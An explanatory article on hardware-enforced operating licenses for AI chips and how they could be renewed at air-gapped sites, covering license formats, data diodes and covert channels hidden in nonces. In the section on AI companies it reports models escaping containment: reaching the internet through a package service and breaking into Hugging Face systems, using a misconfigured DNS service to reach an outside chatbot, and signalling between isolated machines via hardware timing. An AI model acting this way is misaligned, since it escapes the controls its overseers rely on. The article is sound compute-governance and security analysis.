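# Licensing AI chips in air-gapped and disconnected data centers

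## How an operating license for an AI chip works

An operating license for an AI chip is a small signed file that lets one particular chip do a set amount of work or run for a set time. The chip itself reads the license and, when it runs out, stops or slows down until the owner supplies another. A license authority, which could be a national regulator or a treaty body, decides who gets new licenses and holds the secret key used to sign them. The idea comes from compute governance, the attempt to regulate AI through the specialized chips needed to train and run large models. An operating license is different from an export license, which is a legal permission to ship goods abroad.

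Operating licenses are only a proposal so far, and no government appears to require them. The published designs mostly assume that a chip's owner can easily fetch a new license. Many computers do not fit that assumption. Classified government clusters and some research facilities are air-gapped, meaning their computers have no network connection to the outside, while a ship or a remote station may have a connection only some of the time. Whether licensing could work at such sites depends a good deal on what the chip checks and when.

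### Why the designs rely on expiry

The case for operating licenses rests mostly on theft and smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but it has little control over a chip after it is sold. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a reported case in which a smuggler bought 2,400 chips through a Malaysian front company. The smuggler kept them in a data center in Malaysia long enough to satisfy inspectors, then sent them to China. No widely deployed technology could stop the new owner from using them. In October, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) relayed reports that US officials see gaps in the company's due diligence. The Chip Security Act, still pending in November 2026 according to Newsroom America's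 *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), concerns where exported chips are, not whether they may run.

Operating licenses would make a diverted chip lose its value fairly quickly. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) argues that stolen chips would not work for long, and that a smuggler would have to keep sending the regulator false applications. If a random inspection showed that some chips were missing, the regulator could stop issuing licenses for just those chips.

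An authority can also withhold licenses from owners who have broken no rule. Petrie notes that regulators could hold back licenses more broadly if someone detected very dangerous capabilities in a new AI model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes this as a "controllable pause button" for governments or international bodies. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a narrower version, in which a chip needs a license only for particular actions, such as a very large training run, and the developer must first pass some type of audit. CNAS points out in the working paper that an authority can also require owners to install security updates for their chips to run at all.

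An AI chip with an operating license works only while it holds recent permission, much as a train brakes when the driver lets go of the dead man's handle. To revoke permission, the authority stops renewing it. The alternative is to let every chip run freely and send an "off" command to the ones that should stop, but *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) argues that nobody can reliably get such a signal to a chip that sits in an unknown place, behind physical shielding, with no internet connection. A smuggler could block the command by unplugging a cable.

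Requiring a current license causes problems at disconnected sites, because a lawful cluster whose courier is late stops just as a smuggled one does. Revocation also isn't immediate, since a chip keeps running on whatever allowance it already holds. The exposure window is the longest time that chips can keep running after the authority decides to stop renewing their licenses. Larger licenses reduce the number of deliveries an isolated site needs but lengthen the exposure window.

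### The license, the meter and the throttling action

The idea took its present form in two reports published in January 2024. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, proposed "operating licenses" for data center chips. A dedicated security module on each chip would make its operation depend on a license key that the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews, much like a product key for commercial software. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, described a similar mechanism as "offline licensing".

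In the name "offline license", "offline" refers to the check, which happens on the chip without a call to a server. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, describes a chip or firmware that requires a signed authorization with a budget and an expiry, and enforces both without network contact. But somebody still has to obtain the next license, and in that paper's scheme the slower process that issues and renews licenses is online. A chip can therefore enforce an offline license correctly and still stop because nobody at the site could fetch a new one.

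*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) follows the RAND report in dividing any such system into a license, a meter and a throttling action. The license states how much work the chip may do, the meter counts that work, and the throttling action takes effect when no valid license remains.

Designers could meter many things, including elapsed time, energy, arithmetic operations, data moving to and from memory, and traffic between chips. Some reveal more than others about what the chip is doing. Heavy traffic between chips, for instance, suggests a model spread over many of them, whereas energy and clock cycles (the regular ticks that pace a processor) show only that the hardware is busy. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes counting floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic of AI training, because it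 aims to cap the size of training runs. In the 2024 design, Petrie prefers clock cycles because he wants only to switch chips on or off, every AI chip can count cycles, and the count closely tracks time in use. A chip probably also has several clocks, which it could compare to detect tampering.

A license could instead expire on a calendar date. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a signed license file that contains the chip's identity and an expiration date. A date gives the authority a firm end point, but the chip then needs a trustworthy clock that its owner cannot set back, which is harder to guarantee where no outside time signal arrives. A license measured in clock cycles does not need such a clock, but unused licenses do not expire, so owners could stockpile them.

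Throttling can halt a chip completely or only slow it down. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that under the RAND scheme, an expired license drops the chip to 1% of its performance. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 chips would do the work of about 100. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) objects that complete shutdowns disrupt other workloads on the same system, and argues for continuous control instead. The objection has some force at an isolated site, where a halt caused by a late delivery could last for days.

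### Petrie's firmware design, step by step

Petrie's 2024 paper describes the simplest version he could devise, which needs no new hardware. The manufacturer would add the license check to the chip's firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the device, and could send it to chips already in use as an update.

Each license is a small file with an allowance in clock cycles, the device ID of the one chip it is for, and a license ID. The authority signs the file with its private key. The chip holds the matching public key, which can confirm a signature but cannot produce one. That public key sits inside the firmware, and the firmware in turn carries the manufacturer's signature, so an owner cannot swap in a key of his own. After the chip has verified its firmware at start-up, the procedure runs as follows:

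1. The chip looks in its local memory for a license. It accepts one only if the device ID matches its own, the license ID is higher than any it has used before, the allowance is a reasonable number (not negative, for example), and the signature is genuine.
2. If it finds none, it sends an error message asking for more licenses and does no computation until a valid one arrives.
3. If it finds one, it stores the license ID in secure memory, which marks the license as used. Only then does it add the allowance to its meter and begin normal work.
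4. As clock cycles pass, the meter counts down. At zero the chip halts and goes back to the first step.

The example license in the paper allows 10^15 clock cycles. A chip running at about 1.7 gigahertz goes through 1.7 billion cycles a second, so the license lasts roughly 588,000 seconds, or 6.8 days. A chip in constant use would need about 54 licenses a year. The license lasts longer if the chip runs at a slower clock speed.

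Recording the license before the work begins stops an owner from resetting the chip and using the same file again. But, as Petrie acknowledges, whatever remains of a license is lost when the chip powers off. A chip that loses power one day into the example license forfeits the other 5.8 days. Saving the remainder would require memory that only the chip can rewrite. Petrie suggests that a chip hold several licenses at once to avoid needless interruptions. This would be almost essential at a disconnected site, since every restart uses up a license. The chip also needs to take the licenses in order, because it can never use license 11 after taking license 12.

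The chip may have little space for the record. The most secure place for it is a set of eFuses, tiny fuses that the chip can burn but never restore, and Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused eFuse bits. If each license burns one bit and 100 are free, licenses of 6.8 days would exhaust the memory in under two years of continuous running. For the chip to last five years, each license would have to cover at least 18 days, and more if restarts are common. Petrie suggests issuing larger licenses less often. For chips with no suitable memory, he offers a variant in which the chip sends a request containing fresh random data each time it starts, and the authority signs a reply.

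### What the hardware must provide

The chip needs four security features, each of which blocks a way of cheating. It must verify its firmware, or an owner could load a version without the license check. It needs rollback protection, a counter that only goes up and blocks older firmware, because firmware from before the licensing update would still carry the manufacturer's valid signature. It needs memory that an attacker cannot easily rewrite, to record which licenses it has used. And it needs a device ID that is hard to alter, or one license could serve thousands of chips.

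Petrie rates some further features as useful but less important. One is attestation, a signed report by the chip about its own state, such as its firmware version and the licenses it has used. Tamper-evident packaging would help inspectors, and a second meter would allow consistency checks. These checks will deter people only if failing one carries a penalty, perhaps the loss of the rest of the current allowance. An honest site would face the same penalty after a false alarm.

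Nvidia's product brief for the H100, a widely used AI chip, mentions code authentication and rollback protection. Petrie infers from the brief, not from a test on a chip, that the H100 already has the features he ranks highest. He could not tell how much secure memory is free.

The scheme also depends on keeping the authority's private key secret. Anyone who obtained it could issue unlimited licenses, so Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of them, such as two thirds.

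The main weakness of an operating license is determined physical attack. Petrie concedes that the firmware version is vulnerable to it and relies on the cost of repeating the attack on thousands of chips. His 2025 paper proposes putting the license check in thousands of small circuits spread across a future chip. In its January 2024 report, CNAS warned that commercial versions of these security features do not usually have to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. It estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to reach adequate security.

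Ansari reviewed the field in April 2026 and graded 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale. The top grade is "currently deployable." "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research, "requires R&D" mechanisms are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" mechanisms are concepts with no clear way to build them. Ansari graded the mechanisms closest to operating licenses as follows.

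| Mechanism | Rating in 2026 |
|---|---|
| On-chip metering of computation | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires R&D |
| Licensing that the hardware enforces | Requires R&D |
| Remote attestation with a renewable cryptographic license | Near-term if built on existing commercial security features; requires R&D to resist determined adversaries |
| Remote disablement by withholding renewal | Requires R&D technically; speculative politically |

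These grades come from published literature, and where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view. The split grade in the fourth row is probably the fairest guide to Petrie's firmware design. A basic version looks like ordinary engineering, but no version exists that a hostile state could not defeat. Petrie had guessed that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six. The political grade in the last row reflects concerns about sovereignty, since many states would not accept chips whose licenses a foreign authority could let lapse.

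Intel On Demand, a commercial precedent cited by O'Gara and colleagues, requires customers to buy licenses to unlock certain functions of their chips. It shows that paying customers will accept license checks in hardware, but it is weak evidence about owners with a strong motive to break the checks. O'Gara and colleagues call research on licensing for AI chips "currently nascent".

### What the proposals offer disconnected sites

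The proposals cover license renewal without a network only briefly. Petrie (2024) has the owner of air-gapped chips collect their device IDs and send them to the regulator, through a web portal or, at its simplest, by email. The regulator signs the licenses, and the chip manufacturer distributes them to the owner. The paper does not describe how the license files cross the air gap, who may carry them in, or how the site checks what they carry. Petrie (2025) treats offline renewal as an emergency measure for a broken connection, and recommends that licenses last long enough (days, for example) to restore contact through another channel, such as a satellite link or a physically transported storage device.

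O'Gara and colleagues list as an open question how location checks could fit the strict security of data centers that might be air-gapped. An air gap is a harder problem for location checks than for operating licenses. In the usual location check, a distant server sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the reply time limits how far away the chip can be, but measuring it requires a live connection. An operating license doesn't require timing a reply. Its signature is still valid if a courier takes a week to deliver it, though the chip needs enough allowance left to keep working until it arrives.

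## Which data centers are disconnected, and how data gets in and out of them

A license authority needs to know whether a file can get into a disconnected data center without somebody carrying it, and whether anything can come out. Which ways of renewing an operating license could work depends on both, and the many sites loosely called "air-gapped" differ a good deal on them.

| Kind of site | Way in | Way out |
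|---|---|---|
| Fully air-gapped classified cluster | Staff carry removable media through a checkpoint | Staff carry media out after a classification review |
| Isolated network with a controlled transfer point | A one-way device or a reviewed gateway | A separate reviewed channel, or none |
| Ship, field unit or remote station | An ordinary link, when there is one | The same link, unless the site must stay silent |
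| AI company's isolated training network | Services the company runs at its own boundary | The same services, under monitoring and perhaps a cap on bandwidth |

### Classified clusters and government clouds

El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, does classified work on the US nuclear stockpile. It has 44,544 AMD processors, each combining an ordinary processor with an AI accelerator, and draws about 30 megawatts. If each of the 44,544 needed Petrie's example license, which lasts 6.8 days, the laboratory would have to bring in about 2.4 million license files a year. Venado, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, is much smaller, with 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, but its work is closer to what the licensing proposals are meant to cover. In 2025 Los Alamos moved it to a classified network to run OpenAI's reasoning models.

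The commercial clouds that serve intelligence and defense agencies may soon hold far more chips than the laboratories. Amazon announced in November 2025 that it would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity across its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions, with construction to start in 2026. If a current AI chip takes about 2 kilowatts, counting its share of servers and cooling, 1.3 gigawatts could power about 650,000 chips. The number of AI chips in isolated regions will be smaller, because GovCloud customers can connect over the internet and some of the capacity will go to other kinds of computing.

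A classified cloud region is an isolated network whose data centers connect to one another and to agencies' own classified networks. A batch of licenses would therefore need to cross the boundary only once, and the internal network could then distribute it. A stand-alone cluster in a locked hall has no such network. Google sells a product closer to this second case, an edition of its cloud that the customer runs with no connection to Google or the internet, and in 2025 it began offering its Gemini models there. With products like this, an authority would have to deal with many owners of modest clusters as well as a few owners of very large ones.

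More disconnected data centers seem likely. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), a report in MIT's repository, calls air-gapped AI systems a strategic necessity, citing concerns about data sovereignty, security and privacy as language models spread into work such as military strategy.

### Ships, field units and remote stations

Some sites allow a network connection but lack a steady one. The IceCube neutrino observatory at the South Pole sends roughly 100 gigabytes of data north by satellite each day and stores the rest on disks, which leave by plane in the summer. IceCube is not an AI cluster, but its link would be ample for licenses, because ten thousand license files of a few hundred bytes each come to a few megabytes.

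Clusters at remote sites are small so far. Armada, an American company that builds data centers in shipping containers for remote locations, announced a megawatt-scale model in July 2025. At 2 kilowatts per chip, it would hold about 500 chips. The usual difficulty at these sites is that a storm or a broken antenna can delay the next contact.

A warship that is hiding may not transmit at all, but it can still receive. A satellite broadcast could therefore deliver pre-issued licenses, which the authority signs without first receiving anything from the chips. A challenge-response license would not work, because it is valid only as the answer to a fresh number from the chip, which the ship could not transmit under radio silence.

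### AI companies that isolate their own training

In 2026, a draft standard and a change in how a leading laboratory trains its models made it hard to keep treating disconnected AI chips as something only governments have.

The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that brings together security engineers from AI laboratories, data center operators and government specialists. Security Level 5 (SL5) is the top of a scale that RAND introduced in 2024 and means protection that could plausibly stop the most capable states' highest-priority operations. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They mainly have in mind a company whose AI is close to automating AI research.

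One proposal is to air-gap the whole network that a company uses to develop, train and internally run its most sensitive models, with no external network connections allowed. The network may span several cities over encrypted links, each protected by two encryption devices from different suppliers. "Weight enclaves" inside the network hold the models' weights, the learned numbers that an attacker would most like to steal. Each enclave occupies a single facility, may not connect directly to another enclave, and runs only software that the company has tested and signed.

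Training takes place inside the enclaves, so many of the chips would be there. A license file would therefore have to cross the outer air gap and then the enclave's boundary. Neither seems likely to block a small signed file. The enclave already has to admit new code and requests to the models, and its strictest limit applies to outgoing traffic, which hardware would hold to a fixed rate too slow for anyone to get the weights out in a useful time.

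In the same draft, Thiergart and colleagues say each accelerator in an enclave should have an identity key set at manufacture, verified firmware, tamper protection and attestation. Petrie lists much the same requirements for an operating license, plus a record of used licenses. So the sites that are hardest to reach might end up with the chips best able to enforce a license, though not soon. Thiergart and colleagues find gaps in current products and note that the manufacturers' threat models leave out physical attack. Their draft is version 0.1, and they want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

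OpenAI's most advanced models now use a stored copy of the web instead of the live one during training, Kitson reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (2026). The restriction will stay until safeguards are good enough to justify wider access, according to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 23, 2026) describes offline environments for training and testing these models, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) sets out the company's safeguards from training to release.

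OpenAI is mainly trying to contain its own models, whereas Thiergart and colleagues, in SL5, are mainly trying to keep spies out. A Japanese account of the November document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes three layers: a sandbox that limits what a model may access, virtual machines that separate its work from the underlying computers, and a network and cloud boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet.

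This is not a strict air gap, however. Kitson notes that OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now, because some monitoring and testing still needs outside connections. A company that keeps a few supervised connections for its own purposes could probably keep one for license renewals instead of using a courier.

It is less clear whether OpenAI would want to, because its models have used supporting services of this kind to reach outside systems. In July, during a cybersecurity test, a research model reached the internet through an internal service that fetched software packages, then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On September 20, an agent in training exploited a badly configured DNS service, which translates internet names into addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable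 models until October 1. A license server connected to both sides of the boundary would be another such service, and OpenAI would have to defend it against its own models as well as outsiders.

OpenAI has also built something that resembles an operating license. A central system called Control Room can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. 日本時事新聞 explains that the delay exists because the servers running the models briefly store the result of their last permission check. If Control Room itself fails, output from frontier research jobs stops too. In chip licensing terms, the exposure window is 35 seconds, and the system halts when permission doesn't arrive. This works because everything involved is on one internal network under one owner. An outside authority renewing licenses across an air gap would find even a 35-day window hard to achieve.

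### How files get across the boundary

The oldest method is removable media. Someone copies files to a disk or flash drive outside, takes it to a checking station, and then to a machine inside. The disk or drive can also carry malware. In 2008 a flash drive infected US Central Command's classified networks, and the Pentagon responded by banning such drives for more than a year. Secure sites now commonly scan media on a separate computer first, and many accept only write-once discs or registered drives.

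The SL5 draft makes the checking station a required part of the building. All external data arrives in a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. Software there screens the data, passes what is clean and quarantines the rest, and people then review what the software has flagged. The screening has to look for ordinary malicious code and for material meant to corrupt an AI model, such as poisoned training data. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that detecting such corrupting material against a skilled attacker remains an open research problem.

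License files should be among the easiest things to screen. Each has a few fixed-length fields and a signature, so a checking station that holds the authority's public key could discard any file with the wrong size or a bad signature. No AI model needs to read them. Petrie's design would also need firmware updates, and a site would reasonably want to examine each one for weeks before installing it.

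A site that moves files often can install a cross-domain guard, a device that joins two networks of different sensitivity and passes only what its rules allow. The guard might accept a single file format, rebuild each file from its permitted fields, and hold anything unusual for a person to examine. Guards can pass data in both directions. They are specialized equipment, and according to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalog of security controls, the filtering in high-assurance guards is generally not available in off-the-shelf commercial products.

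### How a data diode works

A data diode is a device whose hardware lets data pass in only one direction. In a typical diode, a single optical fiber runs from a light source on the sending side to a sensor on the receiving side. The sending side has no sensor and the receiving side has no light source, so no software change can make the receiving side transmit. A firewall also blocks traffic, but it relies on software rules, which an attacker may be able to change.

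Ordinary file transfer relies on a conversation in which the receiver confirms each piece and asks again for any that went missing. Since a diode rules that out, it needs a helper computer at each end. A batch of licenses would get through like this:

1. The authority's server, or the site's own staff, sends the batch to the helper computer outside, over a normal two-way connection.
2. The outside helper cuts the batch into numbered blocks and adds checksums and spare blocks, from which the far end can rebuild any that get lost.
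3. The light source sends the blocks down the fiber, often more than once.
4. The helper inside collects the blocks, rebuilds the files and compares the checksums. If too much is missing it can only discard the batch and wait for the next repeat.
5. The inside helper opens a normal connection to the internal network and passes the files on for screening, after which they go to a relay, a server inside the site that hands licenses to the chips.

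Data diodes are fast enough to deliver licenses. Owl Cyber Defense's *next gen high speed data diode solutions*, a manufacturer's brochure, advertises file transfer at up to 100 gigabits a second. At that speed, licenses for every processor in El Capitan would transfer in about a millisecond. The brochure also lists support for NTP, the protocol computers use to set their clocks. That could help with licenses that expire on a calendar date, but the site's owner controls everything between the diode and the chip. Even if the authority signed each time message, the owner could delay the messages to keep the chip's clock behind.

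An inward diode lets data into the data center but not out, so the authority can't learn through it whether a batch of licenses arrived. The authority has to resend batches without knowing whether they are needed, or wait for someone to phone. It also can't receive a challenge from a chip, so an inward diode on its own works with pre-issued licenses but not with challenge-response ones.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes purpose-built AI data centers for running trained models, designed to SL5. The plan divides each facility into strictly separate parts, places diodes between areas with different levels of trust, and uses mathematical proof to check the protocols for moving data between them. Such a facility would need an outward path as well as an inward one, because it has to send out the models' answers. With a separate diode for each direction, designers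 can examine each path by itself, and an attacker who abuses one gains no control over the other.

RAND considers the technology proven and says the centers could be built now. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but concedes that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for general use. Comer, who is at RAND, and Young chose a similar design in their March slides, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026). Their center tolerates delay and works intermittently, with fixed software, no networking, few physical inputs and hardly any staff on site.

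A center of this type is built partly to keep its software fixed, so the firmware update that Petrie relies on would not help. The license check would have to be in place when the center opened. With few staff and few physical inputs, there may also be nobody to plug in a drive, so the diode would be the natural route for licenses.

### Why data goes in more easily than it comes out

The rules for moving data between networks treat the two directions differently because the risks differ. NIST SP 800-53, whose text Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, tells organizations to examine transfers between security domains for unsanctioned information, such as malicious code, executable code that could disrupt the destination, and information inappropriate for release from the source network.

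A license entering the data center comes from an unclassified source and contains nothing secret, so it only needs to be checked for harmful content. Software can do this quite well for a short file in a known format. For a message leaving the data center, the main question is whether the information may be released, which depends on what it means. The NIST catalog allows for human review where fully automated decisions are not possible.

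US secrecy law also restricts what data can leave a classified site. Under Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order that governs most classified information, anyone who extracts or summarizes classified material has to carry its classification over to the new document. In practice, a site treats a file from a Top Secret system as Top Secret until a trained reviewer decides otherwise. The order also allows a compilation of unclassified items to be classified if together they reveal something that the separate items do not. Nuclear weapon design information falls under the Atomic Energy Act instead, which treats it as classified from the moment anybody creates it.

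The compilation rule is the one most likely to block a license request. A reviewer could reasonably refuse to release a list of every serial number in a particular intelligence agency's cluster, even though each number was printed on a box that passed through many warehouses.

Private companies have no classification law to apply to their own secrets, but the SL5 draft also treats outgoing data more strictly than incoming data. Incoming data has to pass screening, while outgoing data from a weight enclave is subject to a hard rate limit whatever its content, because Thiergart and colleagues assume that an attacker may get past every filter. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* gives the example of a limit of 5 kilobits a second, at which moving the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters takes more than three years. At the same rate, a list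 of 10,000 chip identifiers, at 16 bytes each, would take a little over four minutes. A bandwidth cap that stops the theft of a model would therefore barely delay a license request, so the obstacle to sending one from a company would be policy rather than capacity.

### What a license request could give away

None of the licensing proposals examines in any detail what a renewal request would reveal to whoever reads it. Even the bare list of device IDs that Petrie asks for reveals a lot.

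The number of IDs shows how many chips a site has, which may be the most sensitive fact about an undeclared site. The manufacturer can match each ID to a product, so the list also shows which models the site has and roughly their total computing power. Sales records show who bought them. If chips sold to an ordinary contractor turn up in a request from a defense ministry, the authority learns how the ministry buys its hardware, and perhaps where it keeps it. Little of this would matter for El Capitan, because the laboratory publishes the machine's specifications.

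Repeated license requests show how busy the chips are. A cluster of 10,000 chips in constant use would need about 540,000 of Petrie's example licenses a year. If the site orders half as many, its chips are idle about half the time or run at a slower clock speed. A sudden rise might mean that a large training run or a military operation has started. Chips that drop off the list have probably failed or moved. Somebody who could read several years of requests from a weapons laboratory would learn something about its schedule, even without knowing what it computed.

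A site could hide most of that pattern by requesting the same number of licenses for every chip on a fixed schedule, whether or not it needed them. The authority would then learn the cluster's size but not how its use varied over time. But the site would also accumulate unused licenses, which would lengthen the exposure window.

Signed reports from the chips would disclose more. If a report includes the firmware version, the authority, and anyone who steals its files, can work out which known flaws the site hasn't fixed. A challenge-response request also contains a nonce, a number that the chip generates and uses only once. Because well-encrypted data looks as random as a nonce should, a reviewer can't tell whether the chip drew the nonce at random or compromised firmware hid data in it.

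With 32-byte nonces, a cluster of 10,000 chips would send out only 320 kilobytes in each round of renewals. At one round a week, the 70-billion-parameter model would take about 4,000 years to leak, but a 32-byte encryption key would fit into a single nonce. Hidden channels are also a realistic concern. Kitson reports that when OpenAI set its own models to attack its containment, some of them passed messages between supposedly isolated machines by manipulating hardware timing.

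One response is to put a trustworthy recorder on the boundary. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes taps on every data-carrying wire between a cluster and the outside world. The taps compute a hash, a short fingerprint, of everything that passes. An auditor can later demand the original data behind any hash and have a privacy-preserving facility check it. A gateway device would remove signals hidden in timing or in the headers of network messages, which later checks on the hashes could not catch. The proposal is meant to let one party verify another's computing, a problem related to licensing but distinct from it. The operator of a secret site might accept a recorder that kept only hashes, but would still have to agree to produce the original data when the auditor asked.

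## What a renewal must send into the site and what must come back out

Published designs prevent a chip from reusing a license in two main ways. In the first, the chip keeps a permanent record of used licenses, so the authority can sign new ones at any time and data only has to flow into the site. In the second, the chip needs no such record, but a nonce from the chip must leave the site before the authority can sign a license.

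*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* argues that offline licensing can work "even in air-gapped environments". This is true of licenses signed in advance, but licenses that depend on a nonce work only if the site releases new data at every renewal, which a classified cluster may refuse to do.

### Licenses signed in advance

Licenses in Petrie's main design from 2024 carry increasing ID numbers, so the authority can number them from its own records. If it last signed license 14 for a chip, it signs license 15 next, whether or not the chip has started using 14.

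The authority needs only a list of device IDs, which may not have to come from the site. Petrie has manufacturers keep track of a public key for each chip, to check the chip's attestation reports. The manufacturer or the owner could therefore hand over the IDs when the chips are sold, before they enter a secure building. The authority would keep signing licenses for chips that had since failed, but this would do no harm because no other chip would accept those licenses.

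Each license takes up 96 bytes, made up of a 16-byte device ID, an 8-byte license number, an 8-byte allowance and a 64-byte signature, so one license for each of 10,000 chips comes to slightly less than a megabyte. If a batch is lost, the authority can send the same files again, and a site that ends up with both copies gains no extra allowance. The authority shouldn't sign licenses with new numbers to replace a batch it believes lost, because if the first batch then turned up, the site would have twice the allowance.

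Intel has sold server processors that accept licenses in roughly this way. According to Intel's documentation for its On Demand product (2022), each license specifies the one processor it is for, and software on the machine writes it into a small buffer on that processor. The processor keeps a count of licenses that "always goes up". The documented commands for installing a license don't require a challenge from the processor first.

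On Demand is a limited precedent. Its licenses unlocked extra features, and although the processor metered their use, the documentation describes no usage allowance that runs out. The product also appears to be discontinued. TechSpot reports that Intel no longer plans to support the project, whose public code repository was archived in November 2025.

### Licenses that depend on a nonce

Petrie's 2024 fallback for chips with no suitable memory belongs to this second group. The chip sends out random data each time it starts, and the authority can sign this request immediately if it has already approved the chip. The chip then works for a set number of operations before it has to send another request.

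His 2025 paper makes this kind of exchange the basis of a new chip. A firmware check is a single point of failure, so an attacker with good laboratory equipment might defeat it once and have the whole chip. Petrie proposes spreading thousands of independent "security blocks" through the chip instead. Each block does a small job that the chip can't do without, such as an addition, or sending data left or right according to the first bit of its address. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the jobs they do. A renewal works as follows:

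1. When the chip powers on, every block has a usage allowance of zero and refuses to do its job.
2. Each block generates a 128-bit nonce, using a ring oscillator, a small loop of logic gates with unpredictable timing.
3. A controller on the chip collects the nonces and passes them to the owner, who sends them to the authority.
4. The authority signs a separate license for each nonce and returns them all.
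5. The controller delivers each license to the right block.
6. The block checks the signature against a public key built permanently into its circuitry. If the license is genuine and matches the nonce, the block adds to its allowance.
7. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero the block stops doing its job, and the chip can no longer compute correctly.

The controller, the owner's network and the courier don't have to be trustworthy, because an altered license will fail the check in step 6. The blocks hold no secret that an attacker could extract. Petrie estimates that each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of a chip the size of Nvidia's H100.

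These calculations are for a chip that doesn't exist. Ansari sees the redundancy as the design's strength but considers it weak against tampering, since the blocks are spread across the surface of the chip with no single tamper-proof enclosure around them. Petrie also doesn't explain how the blocks would stay synchronized. If each block counts its own operations, those in the busiest part of the chip will run out first, so they will determine when the whole chip needs renewing.

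### How much data each round moves

Petrie notes that the nonces require about 10 kilobytes of output, and that this may especially worry operators of air-gapped data centers. The figure appears to be for one chip, since 1,000 blocks with 16-byte nonces produce 16 kilobytes. A cluster of 10,000 such chips would send out 160 megabytes each round. If each signature takes 64 bytes, a common size for the type Petrie chose, about 640 megabytes would come back.

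The incoming data would fit on a CD, and an authority that could make 10,000 signatures a second would produce all 10 million in about 17 minutes.

The outgoing data is more of a problem. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* gives the example of a cap of 5 kilobits a second. At that rate, 160 megabytes of nonces would take three days to leave the site, while a list of device IDs would take a few minutes. Petrie's estimate of how often two nonces might coincide assumes that each block gets two licenses a day, far more than a site with that cap could manage.

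A site could raise the cap, but the nonces could then be used to steal a model. If compromised chips hid pieces of a 70-gigabyte model in their nonces, they could get it all out in about eight years at one round a week, or in seven months at two rounds a day. With a single weekly nonce per chip, it would take about 4,000 years. The thousands of blocks that protect a chip against physical attack also make its renewal requests much more dangerous to the site.

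### Why a reviewer can't clear a nonce by reading it

Petrie doesn't say why nonces would worry an air-gapped site more than other data. The likely reason is that a reviewer can check a device ID against an inventory but can't tell a nonce from an encrypted secret, even with statistical tests.

Arms control negotiators faced a similar problem. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) describes a protocol that the United States considered in 1978. It would have let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The Soviet side would have needed signed messages that the Americans couldn't forge, but the signatures could carry messages that nobody could detect. Ten bits are enough to identify one silo in 1,000. Early versions of the technique could hide only a couple of bits, but by 1998 the most popular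 signature schemes could hide a couple of hundred.

Desmedt (1988), in *Subliminalfree Authentication and Signature*, proposed that the host country alter the messages as they pass through. His "active warden" mixes its own random numbers into the exchange between sender and receiver. The receiver can still confirm who sent the message, but the sender no longer controls the random-looking parts and so can't hide anything in them.

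This could probably work for license requests, though neither Desmedt nor Petrie applies it to them. The site would run a gateway that combines each nonce with its own secret random number and sends out only a hash of the two, so anything hidden in the nonce would stay inside the site. The authority would sign the hash. The security block would receive the signature and the gateway's number, recompute the hash from that number and its own nonce, and accept the license if the result matched the signed hash.

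The hash is necessary because the owner controls the gateway. If the gateway added its number to the nonce instead, the owner could pick a number that made the new sum equal an old one, and reuse an old license. With a good hash, nobody can find such a number in practice.

The gateway could also combine all the nonces from one chip in a hash tree, with a fixed size limit so that one signature couldn't cover a second chip. This would cut the outgoing data from 16 kilobytes to 32 bytes per chip. Each block would need extra circuitry to check its place in the tree, and the site would have to trust its gateway. Desmedt also warns that a sender can signal through timing, which his method doesn't prevent. Sending batches of a fixed size at fixed times would remove most of that opportunity.

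A hostile authority could also hide instructions in the signatures it sends into the site, although only an already compromised chip would act on them. Licenses signed in advance carry the same risk. One remedy is a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message, as a common form of RSA does, so that the signer can't vary the signature to hide instructions. The site would also have to insist on consecutive license numbers and a standard allowance, since an authority free to choose either could use it to send a code.

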